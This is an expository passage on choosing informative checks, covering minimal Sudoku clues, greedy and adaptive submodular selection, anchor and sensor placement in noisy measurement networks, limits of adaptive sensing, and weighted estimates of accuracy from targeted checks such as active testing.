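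Few grids have a 17-clue puzzle, the minimum. McGuire and colleagues searched one in every 5,000 of the 5.5 billion grids and found such puzzles in only nine. Eppstein and Zhang construct 9 × 9 grids that need at least 18 clues. Each is made of nine 3 × 3 Latin squares, in which each of three digits appears once in every row and column. A single clue in such a square leaves the other two digits free to swap, so each square needs at least two.

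The block rule in Sudoku also reduces the number of clues needed. Eppstein and Zhang give a 4 × 4 Latin square that needs five clues. Exchanging its second and third rows produces the grid 1234, 3412, 2143, 4321, which still needs five clues as a Latin square but only four as a Sudoku.

### The greedy rule

For a setter, every cell rules out the grids that differ from the true one in that cell. The natural greedy rule is to reveal the cell that rules out the most remaining rivals, and repeat. It can be beaten. Suppose there are six rivals, and three cells are available:

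- Cell A rules out rivals 1, 2, 4 and 5.
- Cell B rules out rivals 1, 2 and 3.
- Cell C rules out rivals 4, 5 and 6.

The greedy setter picks A, then needs both B and C to rule out rivals 3 and 6, and so uses three clues when B and C alone would have been enough.

A questioner can't know in advance how many rivals a cell will rule out, because that depends on the cell's answer. The greedy rule for this case is *generalised binary search*. With yes-or-no answers, the questioner reads the cell that splits the remaining solutions most evenly. With more possible answers, they read the cell that leaves the fewest solutions on average. On the 4 × 4 Sudoku, the first checks are r1c1 and r4c4, and the questioner always finishes within five checks. No method can guarantee fewer.

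### What the greedy rule guarantees

The guarantees for greedy rules come from diminishing returns. Let f(S) be the number of rivals that the clues in S rule out. The function f is submodular if, whenever S is contained in T and e is a cell outside T,

f(S ∪ {e}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {e}) − f(T).

For the setter, adding clues never increases the number of remaining rivals that another cell would rule out, because a cell can't rule out a rival that is already gone. A theorem of Nemhauser and colleagues therefore guarantees that k greedy clues rule out at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the rivals that the best k clues could. If greedy clues are added until no rivals remain, the number of clues is at most 1 + ln M times the minimum needed, where M is the most rivals that any one cell rules out.

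The questioner chooses each cell after seeing earlier answers, so Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, extended the definition to plans. Let ψ be the answers so far and Δ(e | ψ) the average gain from checking e next. The problem is *adaptive submodular* if Δ(e | ψ) never rises as answers are added to ψ. Golovin and Krause proved that this holds when the gain is the share of solutions ruled out and all solutions are equally likely. In the 4 × 4 Sudoku, r2c3 rules out an average of 216 grids as a first check, 48 once r1c1 is known to be 1, and 13 once r4c4 is also known to be 2.

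Information gain doesn't have this property. The gain from r2c3 is 1.79 bits after r1c1 shows 1, but it rises to 1.92 bits after r4c4 shows 2.

The 63% guarantee also holds for adaptive submodular problems, but it is trivial in the Sudoku, where any first check rules out 75% of the grids. The number of checks needed to reach one solution is usually more important. For n equally likely solutions, Golovin and Krause prove that generalised binary search takes, on average, at most (ln n + 1)² times as many checks as the best plan. They originally claimed a factor of ln n + 1, but Nan and Saligrama found a flaw in the proof in 2017.

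Later work brought the bound back to a single logarithm. According to *Lower Bound on the Greedy Approximation Ratio for Adaptive Submodular Cover* (2024), *Minimum Cost Adaptive Submodular Cover* (2022) established a factor of 4(1 + ln Q), where Q is the total value the plan must reach. Szyfelbein (2026), in *Simpler Logarithmic Approximation Algorithms for the Optimal Decision Tree*, gives the factor as 4 ln n for n equally likely solutions.

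For 288 grids that factor is about 23. The best plan takes more than four checks on average, so the bound allows over 90 checks on a grid with 16 cells. The 9 × 9 bound also exceeds the number of cells. Such bounds are useful only when the best plan checks a tiny share of the cells. In a row of a million cells with zeros up to some point and ones after it, the best plan takes about 20 checks, and the bound limits the greedy rule to about 1,100. The greedy rule is binary search there, so it also takes about 20.

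A much better general guarantee is unlikely. Finding the best plan is NP-hard, and Szyfelbein reports that for most versions of the problem, under standard assumptions, no efficient method can guarantee coming within a factor of the optimum that grows more slowly than log n. One exception is minimizing the average number of checks when every check costs the same, all solutions are equally likely and the number of possible answers is fixed. In that case, a greedy rule comes within a factor on the order of log n / log log n.

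Szyfelbein's own algorithm allows checks to have different costs and chooses several at a time. It looks for a low-cost group of checks that together would split the remaining solutions into small enough pieces, makes them one by one until few enough solutions remain, then chooses a new group. Its worst-case cost is at most 3.65 log₂ n times the lowest possible, and its average cost is at most 7.3 log₂ n times the lowest possible.

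The checker may also be unable to count the remaining solutions, as in a 9 × 9 grid with few clues. It can then estimate the gains from a random sample of those solutions, if it has a way of drawing one. The estimates can be rough, because Golovin and Krause's bound on the number of checks only doubles if every check chosen has at least half the gain of the best one available.

The guarantees fail when checks are valuable only in combination. Suppose two cells each hold 0 or 1 with equal chance, and the checker wants to know only whether they match. Reading either cell alone gives no information about this, but reading both gives the answer. A greedy checker who scores each cell by what it reveals about the match would give both a score of zero and have no reason to read either. Golovin and Krause build larger problems of this type, in which groups of cells jointly encode the location of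 a treasure, and prove under standard assumptions that no efficient method can come close to the best plan on them.

### Wrong answers

A wrong answer makes the checker discard the true solution, and there may be no sign of the error. Suppose the true grid is the middle one of the three shown earlier, with a 4 in r3c2, and the checker misreads the 4 as a 1. The left-hand grid then fits all four readings. It is wrong in r3c2 and in three inferred cells, r3c3, r4c2 and r4c3. These four cells form an unavoidable set. Misreading the 4 as a 2 would lead to the right-hand grid, which also has four wrong cells. Only misreading it as a 3 would reveal the mistake, because none of the remaining grids has a 3 there.

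A setter can protect solvers against misprints by putting more clues in each unavoidable set. One clue in every set makes the solution unique. With two in every set, a single wrong clue always produces a contradiction, because no other legal grid differs from the true one in just one clue. With three, the solver can also correct the mistake by finding the grid that disagrees with only one clue. The grid 1234, 3412, 2143, 4321 has four unavoidable sets that don't overlap, so it needs at least eight clues to expose any single misprint and at least 12 to correct one.

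If each reading independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one wrong answer in five checks is 41%. Reading each cell three times and taking the majority answer reduces this to about 13%, but it takes 15 readings, almost enough to read all 16 cells once.

It is often more efficient to keep every solution and give each a weight. After each answer, the checker multiplies every grid's weight by the probability of that answer if the grid were true. Suppose the three grids above are equally likely, r3c2 shows 1, and wrong answers are spread evenly over the other three digits. The left-hand grid then has a probability of 93%, and the other two have about 3.5% each. r3c3 is a good next check because it separates the likely grid, which has a 4 there, from the other two, which have a 1. If r3c3 shows 4, the left-hand grid's probability rises to 99.7%.

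Reading r3c2 again and getting another 1 would have the same effect if the errors were independent. But if the source always gives the same wrong answer for that cell, reading it again adds nothing, while reading r3c3 can still expose the error. Golovin and Krause note that with persistent errors like this, the usual measure of progress may no longer be adaptive submodular, but a suitable substitute can be.

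*A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (2023) gives a guarantee for the harder case of noisy answers, where even the best candidate solution may not fit them all. Its algorithm needs at most on the order of log n times as many queries as the best possible method, where n is the number of candidates. Improving on that factor in general is NP-hard.

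## Placing anchors in a network of measured differences

The rules of a Sudoku are exact, so a correct clue determines a distant cell as reliably as a nearby one. But in many networks, the relations are measured with error. Surveyors measure height differences between neighbouring points, and the devices in a sensor network compare their clocks in pairs. Each measured link adds error, so an inferred value becomes less reliable with distance from the nearest anchor. The checker has to decide which quantities to anchor.

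### Variance along a path

Barooah and Hespanha (2009), in *Error Scaling Laws for Linear Optimal Estimation from Relative Measurements*, study this problem. Each measurement of a link between quantities u and v returns

ζ_uv = x_u − x_v + ε_uv,

where the errors ε are uncorrelated and average zero, with known variances. As before, every connected group needs at least one anchor.

If A is anchored at 10 metres and each measured gap between the four posts along a road has an error variance of 1, B's estimate has a variance of 1, C's has 2 and D's has 3. This is because the variances of uncorrelated errors add up.

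If D is also anchored, at 19 metres, and the measured gaps are 3.3, 2 and 4 metres, then working from A puts B at 13.3 with variance 1, and working back from D puts it at 13 with variance 2. Weighting each figure by the inverse of its variance gives the best estimate, 13.2, with variance 1/(1/1 + 1/2) = 2/3. The second anchor also makes one reading redundant, so the checker can see that there is some error, because the gaps add up to 9.3 metres but the anchors are 9 metres apart.

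Electrical resistances combine in the same way as error variances. In series they add, and in parallel their reciprocals add. If we replace each link with a resistor whose resistance equals the link's error variance and wire all the anchors together, the variance of an estimate is the resistance between its node and the anchors.

### The formula

Some networks can't be reduced to resistors in a line and side by side, so the general result needs a matrix. Give each link a weight equal to 1 divided by its error variance. The *Laplacian* matrix L has the total weight of node i's links in position (i, i), and minus the weight of the link between i and j in position (i, j). Delete the rows and columns of the anchors and call the remaining matrix L_F. Then

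Var(x̂_i) = (L_F⁻¹)_ii.

To derive this, let B be a matrix with one row per link, holding +1 and −1 at the link's two ends, and let W be the diagonal matrix of weights. Then L = BᵀWB. Let B_F keep only the columns of the unanchored nodes, and let y be the readings after subtracting the known anchor values. The best linear unbiased estimate is x̂ = L_F⁻¹ B_Fᵀ W y. The errors in y have covariance W⁻¹, so the covariance of x̂ is

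L_F⁻¹ B_Fᵀ W · W⁻¹ · W B_F L_F⁻¹ = L_F⁻¹.

If the anchors are held at zero volts and one unit of current enters at node i, Ohm's and Kirchhoff's laws give L_F v = e_i, where v is the vector of voltages and e_i has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere. The voltage at i equals both the resistance from i to the anchors and the ith diagonal entry of L_F⁻¹. *A Resistance Distance-Based Approach for Optimal Leader Selection in Noisy Consensus Networks* (Patterson, Yi and Zhang, 2017) proves that this resistance equals the diagonal entry for any number of anchors.

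With only A anchored, the matrices for posts B, C and D are

```
        2 -1  0               1  1  1
L_F =  -1  2 -1     L_F⁻¹ =   1  2  2
        0 -1  1               1  2  3
```

The diagonal of the inverse holds the variances 1, 2 and 3. C and D have a covariance of 2 because errors in the first two gaps affect both. The difference between C and D therefore has a variance of 2 + 3 − 2 × 2 = 1, which is the variance of the one gap between them.

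The difference between two nodes doesn't depend on which single node serves as the reference. *Comparing Measurements of Pictorial Depth* (2026) uses this to place methods, observers and styles of depiction on one scale. It gives the variance of a difference as the resistance between the two nodes.

That also covers the ratings table, because taking logarithms turns each entry of a rank-1 table into a difference. Suppose each logarithm has an error variance of v and the checker has read Ana's three scores, Ben's score for film 2 and Cara's for film 1. The inferred logarithm of Cara's score for film 3 depends on three links, so its variance is 3v. Reading Cara's score for film 2 adds a second path from Cara to Ana, which lowers the resistance between them and cuts the variance to 2v. *Entry-Specific Matrix Estimation under Arbitrary Sampling Patterns* (2024) applies the same idea of resistance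 to estimating single entries.

### How error grows with distance

When there is only one path to the anchor, as in a tree, variance grows in proportion to distance. Barooah and Hespanha work out how much extra paths help in very large networks with one anchor. They classify these networks by whether they can be drawn on a line, in a plane or in space to resemble a regular grid. In a line-like network the variance still grows in proportion to distance. In a plane-like network it grows only with the logarithm of distance, and in a space-like network it stays below a fixed limit at any distance.

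The number of links per node is a poor guide to how fast variance grows with distance from the anchor. On an infinite line where every node is linked to the two nearest nodes on each side, each node has four links, the same as in a square grid. If each measured difference has variance 1, a node 1,000 places from the anchor has a variance of about 200 on the line and about 2.7 in the grid. In a cubic grid, the variance levels off at about 0.5 as distance increases, so a single anchor may be enough for the whole network.

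### A chain of nine

A short chain shows where to put a few anchors. It has nine quantities, numbered 1 to 9, and the eight differences between neighbours are each measured with a variance of 1. The anchors are known exactly, so they count as zero in the mean variance.

| Anchors | Mean variance | Largest variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 8 |
| 5 | 2.22 | 4 |
| 1 and 9 | 1.17 | 2 |
| 3 and 7 | 0.94 | 2 |
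| 2 and 8 | 0.87 | 1.5 |

Between two anchors g links apart, a node d links from one of them has variance d(g − d)/g, and the variances of all the nodes between them add up to (g² − 1)/6. Beyond an outermost anchor, a node's variance equals its distance in links from that anchor, so q nodes there add q(q + 1)/2. In a chain of nine nodes, anchors at 3 and 7 give a total of 3 + 2.5 + 3 = 8.5, or 0.94 per node. Anchors at 2 and 8 give a lower total, 1 + 5.83 + 1 = 7.83.

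In a chain, a single anchor does best at the middle node, which is closest to the others on average. A pair does best when each anchor is close to many nodes and the two are far enough apart to serve different ones. Anchors at the two ends span the chain, but the ends are its least central nodes, with neighbours on only one side.

According to Fitch and Leonard (2014), *Joint Centrality Distinguishes Optimal Leaders in Noisy Networks*, the best two anchors on a long chain lie 20% and 80% of the way along. With more anchors, the formula of Patterson and colleagues makes the gaps between neighbouring anchors about three times as long as the stretch from each outermost anchor to the end of the chain. The gaps can be longer because a node between two anchors gets information from both sides.

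The best positions for the anchors depend on the shape of the network. Patterson and colleagues find the best two anchors in regular trees that have at least four levels below the root. If each node has two branches, both anchors lie two levels below the root, on opposite sides. With three branches they lie one level below it, and with four or more the best pair is the root and one of its neighbours. When each node has many branches, two anchors can cover only a small share of them, and most other nodes reach the anchors through the root.

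Measuring one more difference can be a good substitute for a second anchor. With only quantity 1 anchored, measuring the difference between 1 and 9 turns the chain into a ring and lowers the mean variance from 4 to 1.48. Anchoring quantity 9 instead lowers it to 1.17. If direct checks take far more resources than comparisons, the extra comparison may be the better choice. The task is then to choose which differences to measure. *Comparing Measurements of Pictorial Depth* notes that Ghosh, Boyd and Saberi (2008) treat total resistance as a design objective, since a network with lower total resistance has lower total variance.

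Minimising variance can also leave some links untested. With anchors at 2 and 8, a gross error in the link between 1 and 2 or between 8 and 9 would go undetected. Anchors at 1 and 9 give a higher mean variance, 1.17 against 0.87, but all eight measured gaps then have to add up to the difference between the anchors, so a gross error in any of them would show.

### Choosing anchors in larger networks

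This problem arises in engineering as *leader selection*. In Fitch and Leonard's version, a group of vehicles, sensors or animals has to follow an outside signal. A few members, called leaders, measure the signal directly, and the others adjust to their neighbours while random disturbances push them off course. The total long-run variance is proportional to the sum of the diagonal entries of L_F⁻¹, so the leaders that minimize this variance are also the best anchors.

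The best single anchor is the node with the highest *information centrality*, which is 1 divided by the average resistance from that node to all nodes. Fitch and Leonard extend this to a *joint centrality* of a set, which is high when the members are individually central and far apart. In their example network of 16 nodes, the best single anchor is node 9, the best pair is nodes 2 and 3, and the best three are nodes 6, 10 and 12. No node appears in more than one of these sets. Node 12 is not especially well connected, but it is far from 6 and 10.

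Trying every set soon becomes impossible, since there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten anchors from 1,000 nodes. The greedy method adds the anchor that lowers the total variance most, then repeats. On the chain of nine it picks node 5 first and then node 8 (or 2). The mean variance is then 1.37, which is 57% above the best pair and worse than anchoring both ends. This happens because the greedy method puts its first anchor in the best place for a single anchor and never moves it. On a very long chain, the greedy pair's mean variance is about 56% above that of the best pair.

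Adding a third greedy anchor, at node 2, closes the gap, since 2, 5 and 8 are the best set of three. Replacing node 5 with node 2 in the greedy pair also gives the best pair, and Fitch and Leonard mention algorithms that include such a swap step. They show that on a ring the greedy method finds the best set only when the number of anchors is a power of 2. For three anchors on a ring of 12 nodes, the total variance is 7.5 with evenly spaced anchors and 8.5 with greedy ones.

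Greedy selection still has a guarantee, because adding anchors reduces total variance with diminishing returns. *A Supermodular Optimization Framework for Leader Selection under Link Noise* (2012) uses this to bound the distance from the optimum, both for fixed networks and for networks whose links fail or change over time. In its simulations, greedy selection did much better than choosing leaders at random or by their number of links, and about as well as a method based on convex optimisation. Without anchors the variance is infinite, so the guarantee must measure the reduction from a finite starting point, such as the variance with one anchor.

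Anchors may themselves be noisy. Patterson and colleagues handle this by adding a node that stands for the true reference value. Each check becomes a resistor between the checked node and the reference node, with a resistance equal to the variance of the check. The variance of an estimate is then the resistance between its node and the reference node.

In the chain, the best two anchors stay apart even when the checks are very noisy, contrary to Fitch and Leonard's remark that the best pair is then the two most central nodes. If each check has a variance of 100, checking nodes 3 and 7 gives a mean variance of 51.65, the lowest of any pair, while checking nodes 4 and 5 gives 52.03. The difference is small because noise in the checks accounts for most of the variance in both cases. Noisy checks do move the best pair inwards, from nodes 2 and 8 to nodes 3 and 7.

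### Placing sensors

Sensor placement is a similar problem without measured differences. A *Gaussian process* is a probabilistic model in which the values at any set of places have a joint normal distribution, usually with stronger correlation between nearby places. In this model, the correlations replace the links, and a sensor reading serves as a noisy anchor.

One common strategy, uncertainty sampling, anchors the quantity with the highest variance. On the chain, this rule selects quantities at the ends. With quantity 1 anchored, the variance is highest at 9, and anchoring 9 lowers the mean variance to 1.17. Anchoring 7 instead lowers it to 0.98.

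Krause, Singh and Guestrin (2008), in *Near-Optimal Sensor Placements in Gaussian Processes*, place sensors where they give the most information about the places without one. They measure this with mutual information, as Silva and Carin did for tables. An earlier conference paper with the same title, by Guestrin, Krause and Singh, shows that this criterion produces better placements than choosing the places with the highest variance. It also proves that finding the best placement is NP-complete, and that a greedy method comes within a factor of 1 − 1/e of the best. The guarantee is meant for a small number of sensors, because the criterion would be zero if every place had one and none were left to learn about.

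Greedy placement is still in use. *Schur-MI* (2026) gives a faster way to compute mutual information for robots that gather measurements, and it can account for limits on how far a robot travels. *Optimal Sensor Placement in Gaussian Processes via Column Subset Selection* (2026) maximises the expected information gain by looking for a small part of the covariance matrix that preserves the main features of the whole. It covers static (passive) placement, not sequential (adaptive) placement.

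### When the answers don't change the plan

In these models the static plan loses nothing, because the matrix L_F depends on which nodes are anchored and on the variances of the links, but not on any measured value. If the checker anchors node 2, the variances of all the other estimates are the same whether its value is 14 or 1,400.

The same holds for any linear model with normal errors, known relations and known noise. An adaptive checker may choose different checks depending on the answers, but the posterior variance depends only on which checks it makes. So neither that variance nor its average over all possible answers can be lower than the variance for the best fixed set of the same size. The checker can therefore work out the best plan before making the first check, as in the survey model of Zhang and colleagues.

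The argument concerns variance, so it doesn't apply to a checker who wants to find the largest of the nine values, since a high reading is then a good reason to look nearby. It also requires that the relations and noise levels are known. In a Gaussian process, the checker often has to estimate the correlations from the readings, so early readings can change the best place for later ones.

A faulty link also breaks the conditions. Suppose the chain has anchors at 1 and 9, and the eight measured gaps add up to 20 more than the difference between the anchors. The sum should have a standard deviation of about 2.8, so the mismatch is about seven standard deviations, too large to be ordinary noise. The formula still gives a mean variance of 1.17, because it does not depend on the readings. A checker who suspects one bad link can check node 5 to see which half contains it, and isolate it with three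 checks by continuing to halve. A fixed plan would need to check all seven inner nodes to be sure of isolating it.

### Searching for a few large values in noise

Adaptivity can also have limited value when the unknown object is far from Gaussian, if the noise is large enough. Arias-Castro, Candès and Davenport (2011), in *On the Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Sensing*, study a list x of n numbers, of which at most k are non-zero. Each measurement returns a weighted sum of the whole list plus noise,

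y = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a_n x_n + z.

The checker chooses the weights, whose squares may add up to at most 1, and the noise z has variance σ².

A passive checker can use random weights. If k of the n entries are non-zero and the noise variance is σ², the mean squared error per entry after m measurements is then at most on the order of (k/m) log n · σ². It seems an adaptive checker should do far better by using half of the measurements to find the non-zero entries and putting all the weight on those entries in the other half. If the search succeeded, the error would be (2k/n)(k/m)σ², or 0.001σ² for 1,000 entries, 10 of them non-zero, and 200 measurements.

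Arias-Castro and colleagues prove that no strategy can achieve this in general. They draw each entry at random, so that it is non-zero with probability k/n, and give every non-zero entry the same size, (4/3)√(n/m) σ. Any adaptive strategy then has an error of at least (4/27)(k/m)σ², which is 0.0074σ² in the example. On the hardest lists, adaptivity therefore reduces the error of the best passive strategy by at most a factor on the order of a logarithm.

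This is because finding the non-zero entries uses up the measurements. In the example, those entries have a size of about 3σ. The 200 measurements have a total squared weight of 200, which is 0.2 per entry if the checker spreads it evenly over the 1,000 entries. After all 200 measurements, a non-zero entry stands out by only about 1.3 standard deviations of the noise, which is too little to pick out 10 entries among 1,000. The checker can't concentrate the weight on the non-zero entries without already knowing roughly where they are. The proof shows that any strategy makes at least k/3 mistakes on average about which entries are non-zero, which is more than three here.

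Adaptivity helps a lot when the non-zero entries are larger. In simulations with 512 entries, one of them non-zero, and 128 measurements, the adaptive methods had about the same worst-case error as the passive one. But once the non-zero entry's size passed a threshold proportional to √(n/m), their error quickly dropped to about twice what a checker who knew the entry's position could achieve.

Price and Woodruff (2012), in *Lower Bounds for Adaptive Sparse Recovery*, count measurements for a closely related task where the noise is part of the list itself. For a single large entry, a passive checker needs on the order of log n measurements. An adaptive one needs on the order of log log n, and they prove that no adaptive method can do better. If the checker already has b bits of information about the position, the next measurement can add at most a constant times b + 1. The information can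 therefore grow at most exponentially, and identifying the position takes log n bits. The saving also depends on having several rounds. With R rounds, the checker needs at least on the order of R(log n)^(1/R) measurements.

### Low-rank tables at the noise limit

For low-rank tables, the saving from adaptivity can be much larger, but it takes many rounds. Kacham and Woodruff (2023), in *Lower Bounds on Adaptive Sensing for Matrix Recovery*, consider an n × n table of rank r. Each measurement returns a weighted sum of all n² cells, with noise proportional to the size of the weights. They set the noise close to the level that makes recovery impossible, so the table's strongest patterns barely stand out. A typical cell is then far smaller than the noise. With r = 5 and n = 10,000, it is on the order of 0.02, while a reading of that cell alone would have a noise variance of 1.

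At this level, the passive method of random weights needs on the order of n² measurements, as many as the table has cells. Kacham and Woodruff ask how much a checker gains by working in rounds and choosing each round's measurements in the light of earlier ones. They prove that with k measurements in each round, the number of rounds must be at least on the order of

log(n²/k) / log log n.

If the number of rounds grows more slowly than log n / log log n, the checker needs essentially n² measurements in total, however it chooses them.

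The power method takes on the order of log n rounds, with about nr measurements in each. The checker multiplies the table by r random columns of numbers, then repeatedly multiplies the table, or its transpose (the table with rows and columns exchanged), by the latest result. Each multiplication strengthens the table's main patterns relative to the noise. Multiplying the table by one column gives n weighted sums, so r columns take nr measurements. For the table above, ignoring constants, 13 rounds of 50,000 measurements make 650,000, compared with 100 million for the passive method.

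### Weighted sums and single-entry checks

These bounds concern measurements that mix many entries, and single-entry checks can perform very differently. If a 500 × 500 table holds a single non-zero entry of unknown size and there is no noise, two weighted sums chosen in advance are enough to find it, while single-entry checks may have to cover almost the whole table. If the cells are numbered from 1 to 250,000, the plain sum of all the cells gives the size of the entry, and the sum with each cell multiplied by its number gives the size times the position.

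Adaptivity therefore helps much less when each check can mix entries than when it covers a single entry. The span test gained over passive single-entry plans because those plans can miss the column that matters. A random weighted sum includes every column, so a passive plan made of such sums can't miss it.

A sum may also take more work if it includes more cells. Dutta and Grover (2016), in *Adaptivity provably helps*, count the cells in each sum. Suppose one of 16 cells is non-zero and the checker may make four sums. Bisection uses sums of 8, 4, 2 and 1 cells, or 15 in total. A passive plan based on the same halving puts 8 cells in each of the four sums, or 32 in total. For N cells and on the order of log N sums, they prove that even without noise, any passive plan of plain sums needs a total on the order of N log N cells, while adaptive bisection needs at most on the order of N.

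A single-entry check is a weighted sum with a weight of 1 on one cell and 0 on the rest. The lower bounds for noisy sums therefore also apply to look-ups of different cells with the same noise. In the low-rank example, a checker who has few rounds and reads single cells with a noise variance of 1 must read essentially all of them. The bounds do not limit exact checks, because the lower bound on the error is proportional to σ² and is zero when σ is zero.

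## Judging overall accuracy from targeted checks

The rules so far are for choosing checks that help infer other entries. People also use checks to estimate how much of the whole object is right, and checks chosen for another purpose can make that estimate very misleading. Checking mostly doubtful entries will overstate the error rate. Checking mostly influential entries can bias the estimate in either direction. For example, if the writer of a document took extra care over its central claims, checking those claims will make the rest look better than it is.

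### Weighting each check

Suppose a document makes 1,000 claims, of which 900 are low-risk and 100 are high-risk. A checker verifies 10 low-risk claims and 90 high-risk claims, chosen at random within each group, and finds errors in one of the low-risk claims and 45 of the high-risk claims. The raw error rate is 46%, but 90% of the checks went to the high-risk claims, which make up only 10% of the total.

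*Inverse-probability weighting* multiplies each checked claim by the inverse of its chance of being checked. Low-risk claims had a 10/900 chance, so each checked one counts as 90 claims. High-risk claims had a 90/100 chance, so each checked one counts as 1.11. The checks found 1 wrong low-risk claim and 45 wrong high-risk claims, so the estimated total is 1 × 90 + 45 × 1.11 ≈ 140 wrong claims, or 14% of all 1,000.

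In symbols, let N be the number of claims, let π_i be the chance of checking claim i, and let ℓ_i be 1 if the claim is wrong and 0 if it is right. The estimate is

(1/N) Σ ℓ_i / π_i, summed over the checked claims.

Claim i is checked with probability π_i and adds ℓ_i/π_i to the estimate when it is checked, so it adds ℓ_i on average and the estimate is right on average. This only works if every claim has some chance of being checked and the checker knows that chance. A checker who picks whatever looks suspicious doesn't know how likely each claim was to be picked.

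The 14% estimate is still very uncertain. Each wrong claim found among the ten low-risk checks adds 9 percentage points, so the estimate would have been 5% with none and 23% with two. One error in ten checks is compatible, at 95% confidence, with an error rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45% among the low-risk claims, or about 5% to 45% for the whole document. The high-risk claims add almost no uncertainty because only ten of them remain unchecked.

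If the true rates are 10% and 50%, the weighted estimate has a standard deviation of 8.5 points under this plan. Checking 100 claims drawn at random from the whole document would give 3.3 points. The best split, 84 low-risk and 16 high-risk checks, gives 3.0 points, only slightly better than random sampling.

Targeting saves more checks when the groups' error rates differ more. If only 1% of the low-risk claims were wrong, the best split would be 64 low-risk and 36 high-risk checks, and those 100 checks would be as precise as about 256 random ones.

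### Active testing

In *Active Testing*, Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) use weighting to measure a machine learning model's error when labels for the test data are expensive. They point out that labelling the items the model is least certain about will probably overestimate its error, and by more if the model is overconfident.

Their checker draws M items from a pool of N, one at a time, and can adjust the probabilities after each label. Let q be the probability of the item drawn at step m, among those still unlabelled. Its loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answer is, gets the weight

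v_m = 1 + ((N − M)/(N − m)) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1).

The average of the weighted losses is an unbiased estimate called LURE (levelled unbiased risk estimator). Under uniform sampling, every weight is 1. With 100 labels from a pool of 1,000, the first item drawn gets a weight of 0.28 if its probability of being drawn was five times the uniform probability, and 9.1 if it was a tenth of the uniform probability.

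Drawing items in proportion to their true losses would give the exact average from a single label, because ℓ/q would be the same for every item, but the checker would have to know the losses already. Kossen and colleagues instead use a second model, the *surrogate*, to predict each label, and draw items in proportion to the expected loss. When the aim is to measure accuracy, the expected loss is the surrogate's probability that the first model's answer is wrong.

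A poor surrogate can make targeted checks worse than uniform sampling. This happened in a test of a neural network trained on only 250 images of clothing, when items were sampled by the network's own uncertainty. Such a network makes some confident mistakes, which the checker rarely draws but weights very heavily when it does. A random forest, a different type of model, was the best surrogate in that test because it made different mistakes. The checker also gives every item a minimum probability of being drawn, which limits the weights.

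With full training sets and groups of networks as surrogates, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels on the simpler image datasets and about half as many on CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object. Choosing items by information gain did worse than choosing them by predictive entropy, because information gain leaves out noise, which adds to the error the checker wants to measure.

Expected loss isn't always the best score either. If each answer is either right or wrong and the checker draws with replacement, sampling in proportion to the true chance of error gives, on average, the same variance as uniform sampling. The larger weights on the other items cancel the gain from checking risky items more often. Sampling in proportion to the square root of the chance of error gives lower variance. Kossen and colleagues did measure savings for accuracy, though their checker drew without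 replacement and their surrogates' probabilities were only estimates.

### Adding predictions for the unchecked items

Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, also use a model's prediction f(X_i) of each value Y_i. They check item i with probability π_i and estimate the average of all n values by

(1/n) Σ [ f(X_i) + (Y_i − f(X_i)) ξ_i/π_i ],

where ξ_i is 1 if the checker looked at item i and 0 otherwise. The first term adds up the predictions, and the second corrects them using the checked items.

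In the example with 1,000 claims, suppose a model predicts that 2% of the low-risk claims and 50% of the high-risk claims are wrong. The predictions add up to 18 + 50 = 68 wrong claims. If a wrong claim counts as 1 and a right one as 0, then among the ten low-risk checks, the one wrong claim is 0.98 above its prediction and the nine right ones are each 0.02 below theirs, a net difference of 0.8. Each check represents 90 claims, so this adds 72 wrong claims. The differences among the high-risk checks cancel, so the estimate is again 140 claims, or 14%. The low-risk prediction was poor, but it didn't change the estimate because it was the same for every low-risk claim. Predictions make the estimate more precise when they separate right claims from wrong ones within a group.

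The variance of the estimate is

(1/n) ( Var(Y) + E[(Y − f(X))² (1/π(X) − 1)] ).

For a given number of checks, this is smallest when π is proportional to the square root of the expected squared error of the prediction. The expected error is unknown, so Zrnic and Candès either train another model to predict the size of the errors or, for yes-or-no values, use 2 min(p, 1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of "yes".

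If the model is confident but wrong about a claim, that claim's chance of being checked, π, is close to zero, and one check can dominate the result. Zrnic and Candès therefore mix the rule with uniform sampling. With 100 checks for 1,000 claims, half of them allocated uniformly, every claim has at least a 5% chance of being checked, so no check counts for more than 20 claims.

They compared the number of checks needed to reach the same width of confidence interval.

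| What they estimated | Saving over random checks without predictions | Saving over random checks with predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of Joe Biden's messaging after the 2020 election | over 85% | about 25% |
| Approval of Donald Trump's messaging | over 70% | about 25% |
| Relationship between age and income in census data | about 80% | over 60% |
| Link between two properties of proteins | over 75% | 20–25% |

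For estimating Biden's approval, 100 random checks without predictions are roughly equivalent to 20 random or 15 targeted checks with predictions. Most of the reduction comes from the predictions, and targeting the checks adds a little more. Targeting matters much more in the census data.

Targeted checks did worse than random ones when the model was trained on only ten survey responses. Retraining the model after every 100 new responses fixed this, and targeted checking then needed around 30 to 35% fewer checks than random sampling.

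### When the scores are unreliable

*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) also studies how poor uncertainty scores can make some sampling probabilities extreme, which leads to noisy estimates and wide intervals. *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* (2026) describes two other developments from 2025. Angelopoulos and colleagues choose the balance between checks and predictions instead of fixing the number of checks, and Gligorić and colleagues use the confidence a language model states in words to guide the sampling.

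Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, add predictions to LURE. A cheap model guesses every label, which gives each item a guessed loss ℓ̃_i. If R̃ is the average of these over the whole pool, the checker applies the LURE weights to

ℓ_i − λ(ℓ̃_i − R̃).

The terms in brackets average zero over the pool, so the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ. The best λ multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the LURE estimate and the correction, so a correlation of 0.8 would leave 36% of the variance. The best λ is hard to know in advance, but if the guessed and true losses vary by similar amounts, λ = 1 reduces the variance when ρ is above 1/2, and λ = 1/2 reduces it when ρ is above 1/4. The checker draws items in proportion to the expected size (again a root mean square) of the difference that remains after the correction.

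They tested this on four tables of numerical data and two image datasets, with up to 500 labels and 1,000 trials each. Their method nearly always had a lower median squared error than random checks or LURE. Their confidence intervals needed as few labels as the alternatives, or far fewer, to reach the intended 90% coverage.

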